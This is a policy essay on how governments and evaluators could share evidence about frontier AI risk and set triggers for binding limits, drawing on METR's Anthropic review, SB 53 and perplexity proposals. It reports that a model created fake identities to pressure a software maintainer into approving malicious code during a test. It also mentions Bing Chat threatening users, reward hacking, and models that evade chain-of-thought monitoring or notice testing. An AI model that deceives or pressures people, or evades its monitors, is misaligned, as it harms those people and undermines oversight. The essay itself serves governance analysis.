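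The missing evidence can change the diagnosis. Somebody who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

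Confidential briefings for a few officials would help, but they would not produce a shared diagnosis. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. AI companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, and outside scientists cannot help set standards for practices they know nothing about. Publication also lets readers judge whether an evaluator was competent or just friendly to the company. Cotra works at METR, the nonprofit that has since had the best chance to try publishing evidence this way.

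### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to those models. Anthropic could decline requests, and midway through the examination Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

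Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Across that wider range, Anthropic would make between about 13 months and almost three years of progress at the old pace in the year that Guterres allowed for drafting a framework.

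Adding other developers' models to the analysis lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share. One researcher told METR that AI let people try ideas that once took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave those polls little weight. The figures of 12 and 2 are compatible, because a researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for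 the computers, and all ten may fail.

#### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

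An outsider can be fairly confident that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising faster, but not about how much faster. Readers have to trust METR for the 80% figure and for its finding, reported by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, so its findings should carry considerable weight. But it needs Anthropic's permission to come back, and it admitted that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

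Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish this alarming finding is not a strong reason for a negotiator to believe it, because the finding may serve the company's interests. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like fast progress. The finding also supports the chief executive's argument for an industry-wide slowdown. It does not show whether other developers are accelerating at the same rate.

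METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In public, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa reports, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was therefore accurate, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. They thought it plausible, however, that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. (On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.)

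### The channels now in use

The US government mostly invites companies to share evidence. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

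The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that the order forbids using it to create any mandatory licence or preclearance. A developer can therefore refuse early access without a legal penalty, though TechTarget questions how voluntary the scheme will be for companies that want federal contracts. The order also ties access to a model's release, so a model that a company keeps for its own use may never reach the government this way.

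Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test models under voluntary agreements. Their specialists can find weaknesses while the company still has time to fix them, but the company can decline to renew the agreement.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, which the federal order does not require. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

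Companies also publish risk reports. SB 53 requires some of this reporting and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the companies still select most of the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed, based on other evidence that included its own tests, that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. However, it found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

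| Channel | Who sees what | When | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | US agencies see the most capable models | Up to 30 days before release to other partners | No legal penalty, possibly lost goodwill with a large customer |
| Testing agreements | Government institutes see the models they test | Usually before release | No legal penalty, some embarrassment |
| SB 53 | A California agency sees serious incidents and summaries of internal risks | Within 15 days for most incidents, about every three months for summaries | Up to $1 million per violation |
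| Companies' own reports | The public sees mostly what the company selects | Mostly when the company chooses | Reputation, plus a fine if the company omits a document SB 53 requires |

Some companies are adding evaluators who work on their premises. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, but kept the right to require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) links the move to its chief executive's September promise and to the White House Accord, whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors. On-site evaluators can notice things that nobody thought to send them, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

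None of these channels reaches an international panel directly. The National Security Agency may learn a lot about a model, but it has no duty to tell Kenya or China. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but no Chinese developer.

### How aviation made reporting safe

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake at the same place and survived. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

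The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. NASA removes identifying details before it shares anything. The FAA has promised not to use the reports for enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. It also waives the penalty for many accidental violations if the pilot reported the event within ten days. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year and sends out alerts about hazards, so people can see that reporting does some good.

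Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA began to analyse risks together in the late 1990s through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which aimed to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years. According to the FAA, the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The agency partly credits newer aircraft and regulations, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from shared analysis. Since 2007 airlines have also pooled flight data through MITRE, a nonprofit, so that each can compare itself with the industry average without seeing individual rivals' records.

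Collecting reports is useless if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records showing that planes and helicopters had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in just over three years, and very close 85 times.

AI companies could copy aviation's neutral recipient and its promise not to punish those who report. Anonymity would be harder, because only a handful of developers build frontier models and the details of an incident will often identify the developer. An AI scheme would therefore have to depend more on limiting what recipients may do with a report than on hiding who sent it. Sharing reports was also easier for airlines, because a near miss seldom reveals a trade secret and a crash frightens every airline's passengers. SB 53 keeps incident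 reports out of public records but does not waive penalties for companies that report promptly, so their lawyers have reason to read the definition of an incident narrowly.

### Three levels of access

A tiered scheme gives the public, regulators and vetted evaluators different amounts of detail about the same event. One recent incident shows how it could work. Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer on GitHub, a code-sharing site, into approving malicious code. Bot Mutiny reports that the institute's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm.

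California probably had no right to a report. Apart from cases of death, injury or a catastrophe, SB 53 covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls. Mythos 5 deceived an outsider, and did so during a test. Yet the behaviour is just what a panel assessing loss of control would want to know about. Under a tiered scheme with a broader definition, the information could flow like this:

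| Recipient | What they would receive | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | The affected project, how a test came to reach a real person, whether any of the code spread, and whether other models behaved similarly | First notice in 24 hours, full report in 15 days |
| Vetted evaluators | The complete record of the model's actions and reasoning, and a chance to rerun the test on the company's equipment | As soon as the company starts to investigate |
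| The public | The model's name, what it did, who suffered harm, how often it did so across repeated tests, and what the company changed | 30 days, or earlier if others need to protect themselves |

The public version would omit the maintainer's name and the working attack but include the fact that the model deceived a stranger, because readers need it to judge the risk. A scientific panel could cite the public version and ask the evaluators whether anything they had seen contradicted it.

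Companies will want to move details out of the public tier, so the scheme needs a rule for disputes. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and every evaluator should have at least that right. SB 53 usefully requires developers that redact the documents it makes them publish to describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. A neutral referee could rule on contested passages. Redactions could also expire after a year unless the company shows that the information is still sensitive, because the field moves so fast that it often won't be.

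### The companies' objections

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity alone does not justify withholding information from regulators, who handle trade secrets in many industries. Drug companies, for example, show regulators manufacturing details that they hide from competitors. Mowshowitz proposes that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report, which would at least give refusal consequences.

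The worry about speeding up rivals deserves more respect, because publishing a method for faster AI research could worsen the risk that the evaluators came to study. But publishing a measurement usually reveals less than publishing a method. Every rival already knows that AI helps with research, so they would learn little from a figure of 1.9, while an account of which steps Anthropic has automated, and how, might save them months. Some of what METR saw may be hard to divide this way, since METR said that a few redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing the secret. Outsiders would hear the same reason from a company hiding a dangerous method as from one hiding an embarrassing number, so someone independent needs to see both.

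Evaluators are also targets for thieves and spies. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. In May it found attackers probing its systems, and they had tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the data on their own equipment, as Anthropic does with the METR staff in its offices, but evaluators can then examine only what they can access through the company's systems.

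Competition law is an obstacle to rival developers talking to each other directly. If they exchanged release plans or agreed to slow down together, they could be accused of collusion, and Cotra reports that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is very difficult legally and socially. A neutral body can collect the data instead, as MITRE does for airlines, and governments can say in advance what they will allow. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Governments could issue a similar statement on AI incidents with little effort.

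But pooling works less well with few participants. If two companies submit figures and the neutral body publishes the average, each can work out the other's number exactly. An airline can't do this when dozens of airlines contribute. For frontier AI, the body might have to publish ranges, or report only whether any developer has passed a given level.

### When the evidence isn't getting out

The clearest sign of failure is a panel that cites only what developers choose to publish, and critics already accuse the UN panel of relying too heavily on such sources. An empty incident register is another sign, though it may mean that nothing went wrong. If journalists or outside victims keep discovering incidents first, either the definition of an incident is too narrow or companies are not reporting.

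Redactions can also be a sign of failure when they mainly remove the evidence behind the most important conclusions. For its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR gave each company a private report and a say over which non-public evidence METR could publish, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. This may have been the only way to get four competitors to take part, but it means readers cannot tell whether a gap in the evidence about a company exists because METR had no data or because the company refused to allow publication.

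It is also a bad sign if evaluators lose access after a critical report. An agreement could make this harder by fixing the length of access and the list of checks before the work starts, and by requiring a company that drops a check to explain why publicly.

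## Agreeing when to act before the evidence is complete

Even evaluators with full access to a company's data cannot show governments what next year's models will do. Governments need evidence to choose good measures, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late for those measures to work. The International AI Safety Reports call this the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues say it arises because AI changes quickly, while evidence about new risks and how to reduce them often emerges slowly.

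The time it takes to make a rule adds to the problem. If a parliament needs 18 months to pass a law and companies need another six months to comply, a government that waits to act until today's models are dangerous will end up regulating very different models.

Loss of control is the hardest case. The first Safety Report, which the UK government published in 2025, warned that preparing for it would take a lot of technical work and new expertise in governments. If progress is extremely fast and AI systems deceive their overseers, waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time to prepare. The report also said policymakers should consider the downsides of preparing for something that may never happen.

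*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that developers decide risk by risk when to act. They should work on some severe risks now, although early measures are more likely to backfire, and defer others until they know more about the relevant capabilities. Deferring is safest if capabilities grow without sudden jumps. According to the paper, this is likely as long as inputs such as computing power grow smoothly. But the paper also says that progress may accelerate, and even smooth progress leaves little time to react if it is fast enough.

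### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

Everyone in this dispute accepts that evidence matters. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety, and said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, 17 researchers including Rishi Bommasani argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before making major policy commitments. The investor Martin Casado wanted regulators to wait until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems.

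These positions have a good argument behind them. There is no record of AI catastrophes, so nobody can check estimates of their likelihood against experience. A government that guesses wrong may burden harmless products while the real danger comes from somewhere else.

The main reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), argues that the available evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are much easier to measure than others. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

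Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Industries have used this argument in bad faith, but that does not make it wrong about AI. By the mid-1960s researchers had years of data on smokers' deaths, and nobody has similar data on AI catastrophes.

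More usefully, they distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces evidence.

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence about AI, including registers of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they counted nine as fully in place in the European Union and one each in the United States and Britain. California has since adopted several through SB 53. They concede that the information could lead to stricter rules later, but argue that this would happen only if it persuaded policymakers,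 and that evidence is meant to inform policy.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, also recommends policies that generate evidence. The two camps therefore nearly agree on process rules, but they still disagree about limits on what developers may build or release. When a delegation asks for more evidence, a convener can ask which finding would change its mind, who should produce it and by when. If the delegation also opposes the rules that would produce that finding, it is probably stalling.

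Even a modest rule can overlook some of the models it was written for, though. Casper and colleagues defended using computing power to decide which models developers must register, arguing that at worst it would create some unnecessary paperwork. SB 53 defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

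### When nobody knows where the danger starts

What the parties don't know also affects whether they cooperate. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in an experiment on climate negotiations, published in 2012, with 400 students in Germany.

The students played in groups of ten. Each had €11 to spend and another €20 in a fund. Each could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost most of their fund in a "catastrophe". Before buying, players could propose a group target and pledge a contribution, but neither was binding.

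| Chips needed | Loss per player if the group fell short | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | About eight in ten groups reached the threshold |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | Most groups still reached it |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | Contributions collapsed and groups almost always failed |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | The same |

Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know the threshold, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did little harm. Suppose the threshold is 150 and everybody has agreed to buy 15 chips. A player who holds back one €1 chip saves €0.95, after giving up the €0.05 it would have paid, and triggers a loss of €15. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the player would still lose far more than they saved by holding back.

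Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Each chip after the hundredth cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gets back €0.20 for each €1 spent, while the group as a whole gets €2. All the players would be better off if everyone paid, but each does better individually by not paying.

The same arithmetic shows how much a scientific panel would have to narrow the range. If the threshold could lie anywhere within a range of *w* chips, one more chip is worth €15/*w* + €0.05 to its buyer. That covers the €1 price only if *w* is below about 16. Halving the range from 100 to 50 would be a scientific achievement, but a chip would still earn its buyer only €0.35. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that behaviour differed sharply on either side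 of a dividing line. Better science about AI might therefore do nothing for cooperation for years, then help a great deal once the range is narrow enough.

Uncertainty about damage is harmless only while the expected damage stays large. In a similar experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, published in 2008, half the groups reached their target when failing meant a 90% chance of losing their savings. When the chance was 50%, only one group in ten did, and at 10% none did.

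#### From students to states

The players in the experiments were students with equal power who played once for about €30. Governments differ greatly in power, meet repeatedly, can punish each other through trade, and answer to voters and industries. The experiments are therefore better evidence about incentives than about how often real treaties succeed.

Cooperation might be easier on AI than in the experiment because just two countries, the United States and China, dominate AI computing power, while ten players shared the loss in the experiment. If two players shared the same total loss and the same payments, each would break even on buying a €1 chip, even with the widest range. But much of the harm from an AI catastrophe could fall on other countries, which would weaken the two countries' incentive to cooperate.

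It is also unclear whether AI has a single point beyond which catastrophe follows. Smaller accidents may warn developers first, whereas the students had no such warnings. But a country that breaks an AI limit may gain a lead over its rivals, while a student who held back only saved money.

### Signing before anyone knows who will lose

Not knowing who will benefit most can also make agreement easier. In a model of three countries negotiating over pollution, published in 1998, the economists Na and Shin found that the countries do better if they negotiate before learning how the benefits will be divided among them. Once they know, a country that gains little has a reason to stay out. Economists call this initial ignorance the veil of uncertainty. Charles Kolstad examined the idea in a 2005 paper, but later found that uncertainty affecting all countries alike tends to reduce the number that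 join.

Suppose two countries are considering a common limit on their most capable models. Each would gain $4 billion from a lower risk of accidents. The country that is ahead when the limit takes effect would also give up a lead worth $6 billion.

| | Gain from safety | Lead given up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country ahead | $4 billion | $6 billion | −$2 billion |
| Country behind | $4 billion | Nothing | +$4 billion |

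If each country thinks it has an even chance of being ahead, each expects to gain $1 billion and both sign. If they wait until they know which is ahead, the leader refuses. The other country could still buy its consent for between $2 billion and $4 billion, but paying a rival to accept a safety rule is hard to explain at home.

More generally, a country with a probability *p* of being ahead expects to gain 4 − 6*p* billion dollars, which is positive only if *p* is less than two thirds. The two countries' probabilities should add up to one, but confident delegations may not notice that theirs add up to more. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of being ahead, both will refuse.

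After signing, the countries also find out which of them is ahead. That country could gain $2 billion by leaving, so leaving has to cost it more than that.

The United States and China already have a fairly good idea which of them is likely to lead in AI, because everyone can see who has more computing power. Companies are less certain about their rivals. On Anthropic's own capability index in November 2026, its best released model scored 179.4 and OpenAI's scored 176.4, a narrow gap that partly reflects different test conditions. Neither company can be sure of leading in a year, so this may be a good time for them to agree on limits.

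Negotiators would therefore like to know exactly where the danger begins without knowing who will be ahead at that point, but research tends to reveal both. This is a reason to sign a general commitment early and add the numbers later. Governments also acted early to protect the ozone layer, signing the Montreal Protocol in 1987 before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole.

### Promises that bind only if the danger comes

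A conditional commitment makes a disagreement about forecasts a reason to sign. The parties agree in advance on a trigger, which is an event or measurement that brings a duty into force, and they owe nothing until then.

Suppose two governments are discussing a duty to stop training larger models until outside testers have approved the safeguards. If triggered, the duty would cost each government $5 billion and spare each a $12 billion loss. One government is worried and puts the chance of the trigger at 60%, while the other is doubtful and puts it at 5%.

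| | Worried government (60%) | Doubtful government (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of the conditional duty | $3 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Expected benefit | $7.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Net gain if the duty is conditional | $4.2 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Net gain if the duty starts now | $2.2 billion | −$4.4 billion |

The two governments agree on a conditional duty without either persuading the other. The doubtful government would reject a duty that started now, but it accepts this one because it thinks the condition is unlikely to be met. The worried government gets protection in the situation it fears.

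This works only when the parties disagree about whether the capability will arrive. A government that thinks the capability is harmless, or that the duty is useless, will still refuse. The worried side would have to offer it something else in return or go back to arguing about the risk.

If the trigger occurs, the doubtful government may want to renege, because it now owes $5 billion instead of the $0.25 billion it had budgeted for. It will stay if leaving would end the agreement and lose it the $12 billion of protection. But if it expects the others to carry on without it, it might lose only $1 billion of protection by leaving, and would then renege unless the penalty exceeded $4 billion. It will also want to renege if it thinks the reading was a false alarm.

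The doubtful government may not wait that long. When the chance of the trigger reaches 50%, the expected cost is $2.5 billion, and the government has a strong reason to withdraw or demand a new definition. The four companies that weakened their pause promises as capabilities grew may have been in this position. An agreement can guard against this with a long notice period for withdrawal or a deposit that a party forfeits by leaving. It can also split the duty into smaller steps, so that no single step costs enough to make a breach worthwhile.

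### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a trigger of this sort. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) calls for developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Testers score the model on a long text by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then reversing the sign. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69, using natural logarithms. The precise name for this score is log-perplexity, and it is the number OpenAI published.

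OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers promise not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

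In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out that the proposal has no number for the first limit and no start date. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for safeguards before each step up in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Perplexity has two advantages as a trigger. It can still track improvement when models score near the maximum on many benchmarks, and developers can measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, before they teach the model to act on tasks.

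#### How soon the limit might matter

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, the score would fall from 0.732 to Pachocki's window in two and a half to four months, in February or March 2027. At the old rate, it would take roughly a year and a half to reach the top of the window and more than two years to reach the bottom. Negotiators who trust the recent trend would need to agree on a limit before the UN's next Global Dialogue in May.

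The recent trend may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast fall is partly a one-off. The same graph fits either a lasting trend or a partly one-off fall, so a treaty that relied on the trend would need somebody with the authority to choose between the two readings.

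#### Whose tokens?

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a sentence is equally hard for two models to predict, with a total score of 12 for each. If one company's system splits it into 10 tokens and the other's into 15, the average scores per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so a careless comparison would put its models much closer to any fixed limit.

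Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove most of that problem, and OpenAI staff replied that adjusting was not hard. Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI measured its models on private code that rivals cannot see. A common limit needs a common test that no developer has trained on, so a neutral body would have to keep the test secret.

### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls the measure an excellent research tool but argues that it would make a poor limit by itself because of three drawbacks.

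The most serious problem is that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns by trying tasks and getting rewards. OpenAI's own models show how much this matters.

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

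A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. This mismatch between score and capability can also last for years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz [thezvi], 2026) found little difference between the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make a model's perplexity score look worse. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so a company could adjust the end of pretraining to raise it with almost no loss to the finished product. To look weaker on an index of the finished product's capabilities, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that deliberate sabotage would be simple.

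The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this more dangerous, because a flawed reward can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want. As evidence, he cites automated audits of four models that went through the second stage together, in which misbehaviour scores improve from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. He admits this is preliminary, since the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down for monitors to read.

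Neither company is neutral, because each would be subject to the limit. But Kaplan's main objection rests on OpenAI's published scores, and it is convincing. He would keep perplexity as an early warning and add measures of finished capabilities, of models' ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants a waiting period before a company uses a new model for such research. This wait would address a weakness in any cap on models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that developers could spend the pause inventing better training methods, so capabilities might jump when the cap was lifted.

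Using several measures involves a trade-off between missing dangerous models and stopping safe ones. Suppose two tests each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. A duty that begins when either test is positive would miss only 4% of dangerous models, but it would wrongly stop 19% of safe ones. Parties that fear false alarms will want to require both tests to be positive, which would cut false alarms to 1% but miss 36% of dangerous models. The parties have to negotiate which mistake is worse, because measurement can't settle that question.

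### Acting on an expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

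Counting a company's expectations toward the threshold directly addresses the evidence dilemma. A company that waited to observe the acceleration would need months of data, and by then its models might already be doing much of the research. But outsiders can't observe an expectation. A company could announce that it has met the threshold when that suits its investors or its lobbying, or stay silent when the duty would be expensive. In this case the company did make the announcement, but it had also written the threshold, decided whether it applied, and was the party bound by it.

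An agreement could keep the forward-looking part but take the judgment away from the company. For example, the duty could begin when an independent panel's median forecast gives a more than 50% chance that the speed of research will double within six months. The panel would need confidential data, and its members would need a published record of past forecasts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes some measurements the panel could use, such as how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

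### What a usable trigger needs

- **A definition that strangers would apply in the same way.** "Dangerous capabilities" fails this test. A score on a named test, with rules for running it, can pass.
- **Enough warning.** If a duty takes six months to carry out, the trigger has to occur at least six months before the harm it is meant to prevent.
- **A high price for dodging it.** The parties should ask what a company would lose by faking the reading. For perplexity the answer is very little.
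- **An independent reader.** A company that would owe $5 billion should not be the only one to read the meter. Evaluators working inside the company could do it, provided the company can't send them home after a bad result.
- **A duty written in advance.** If the trigger only starts a discussion, the parties will begin to negotiate just when their interests have moved furthest apart.
- **A rule for missing and disputed readings.** A missing reading should count as a crossing, because otherwise the cheapest response is to stop measuring. During a dispute the duty could apply for a fixed period, say 60 days, while a referee decides.
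- **A way to end the duty.** Pachocki's milestone is a good start, but "a successor" to today's monitors needs a test of its own, such as catching a stated share of planted misbehaviour.
- **A date for review.** The 10²⁶ line shows how quickly a number can go stale, so the parties need a way to replace it together.

Negotiators can tell that a trigger is failing well before any catastrophe. If the parties praise the idea of limits for months but nobody proposes a number, they probably disagree about more than the measurement. It is a worse sign if they change the number every time a model gets close to it.

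## Writing ethical principles that people with different values can accept

A trigger determines when a duty begins, but the parties also need to agree on what the duty should protect. A Catholic bishop, a Chinese official and a software executive may all want people to stay in control of AI, but for very different reasons. They are unlikely to persuade each other before a deadline. A joint ethical framework therefore needs wording that each can accept without giving up those reasons, and that is specific enough to guide the people who apply it.

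### Two ways to agree without sharing reasons

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy can hold together when its citizens will never share a religion or a moral theory. He argued that people with opposed world views can accept the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. For example, a Catholic might reach them through the natural law tradition and a secular humanist by another route (Legal Theory Lexicon, 2004). Rawls compared the shared principles to theorems that follow from several sets of premises.

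Rawls also required supporters of an overlapping consensus to keep supporting it even if their own side became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed this test, because both thought a ruler should suppress heresy and would have dropped toleration if they had won. Rawls called toleration of that kind a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. His typical example was a treaty between two rival states.

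Rawls's work is a difficult basis for a global AI framework because he was writing about democracies whose citizens already share some political ideas, such as that citizens are free and equal. The United States and China don't share such ideas, so by his classification an AI agreement between them would begin as a truce. Its drafters would have to ensure that each country would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

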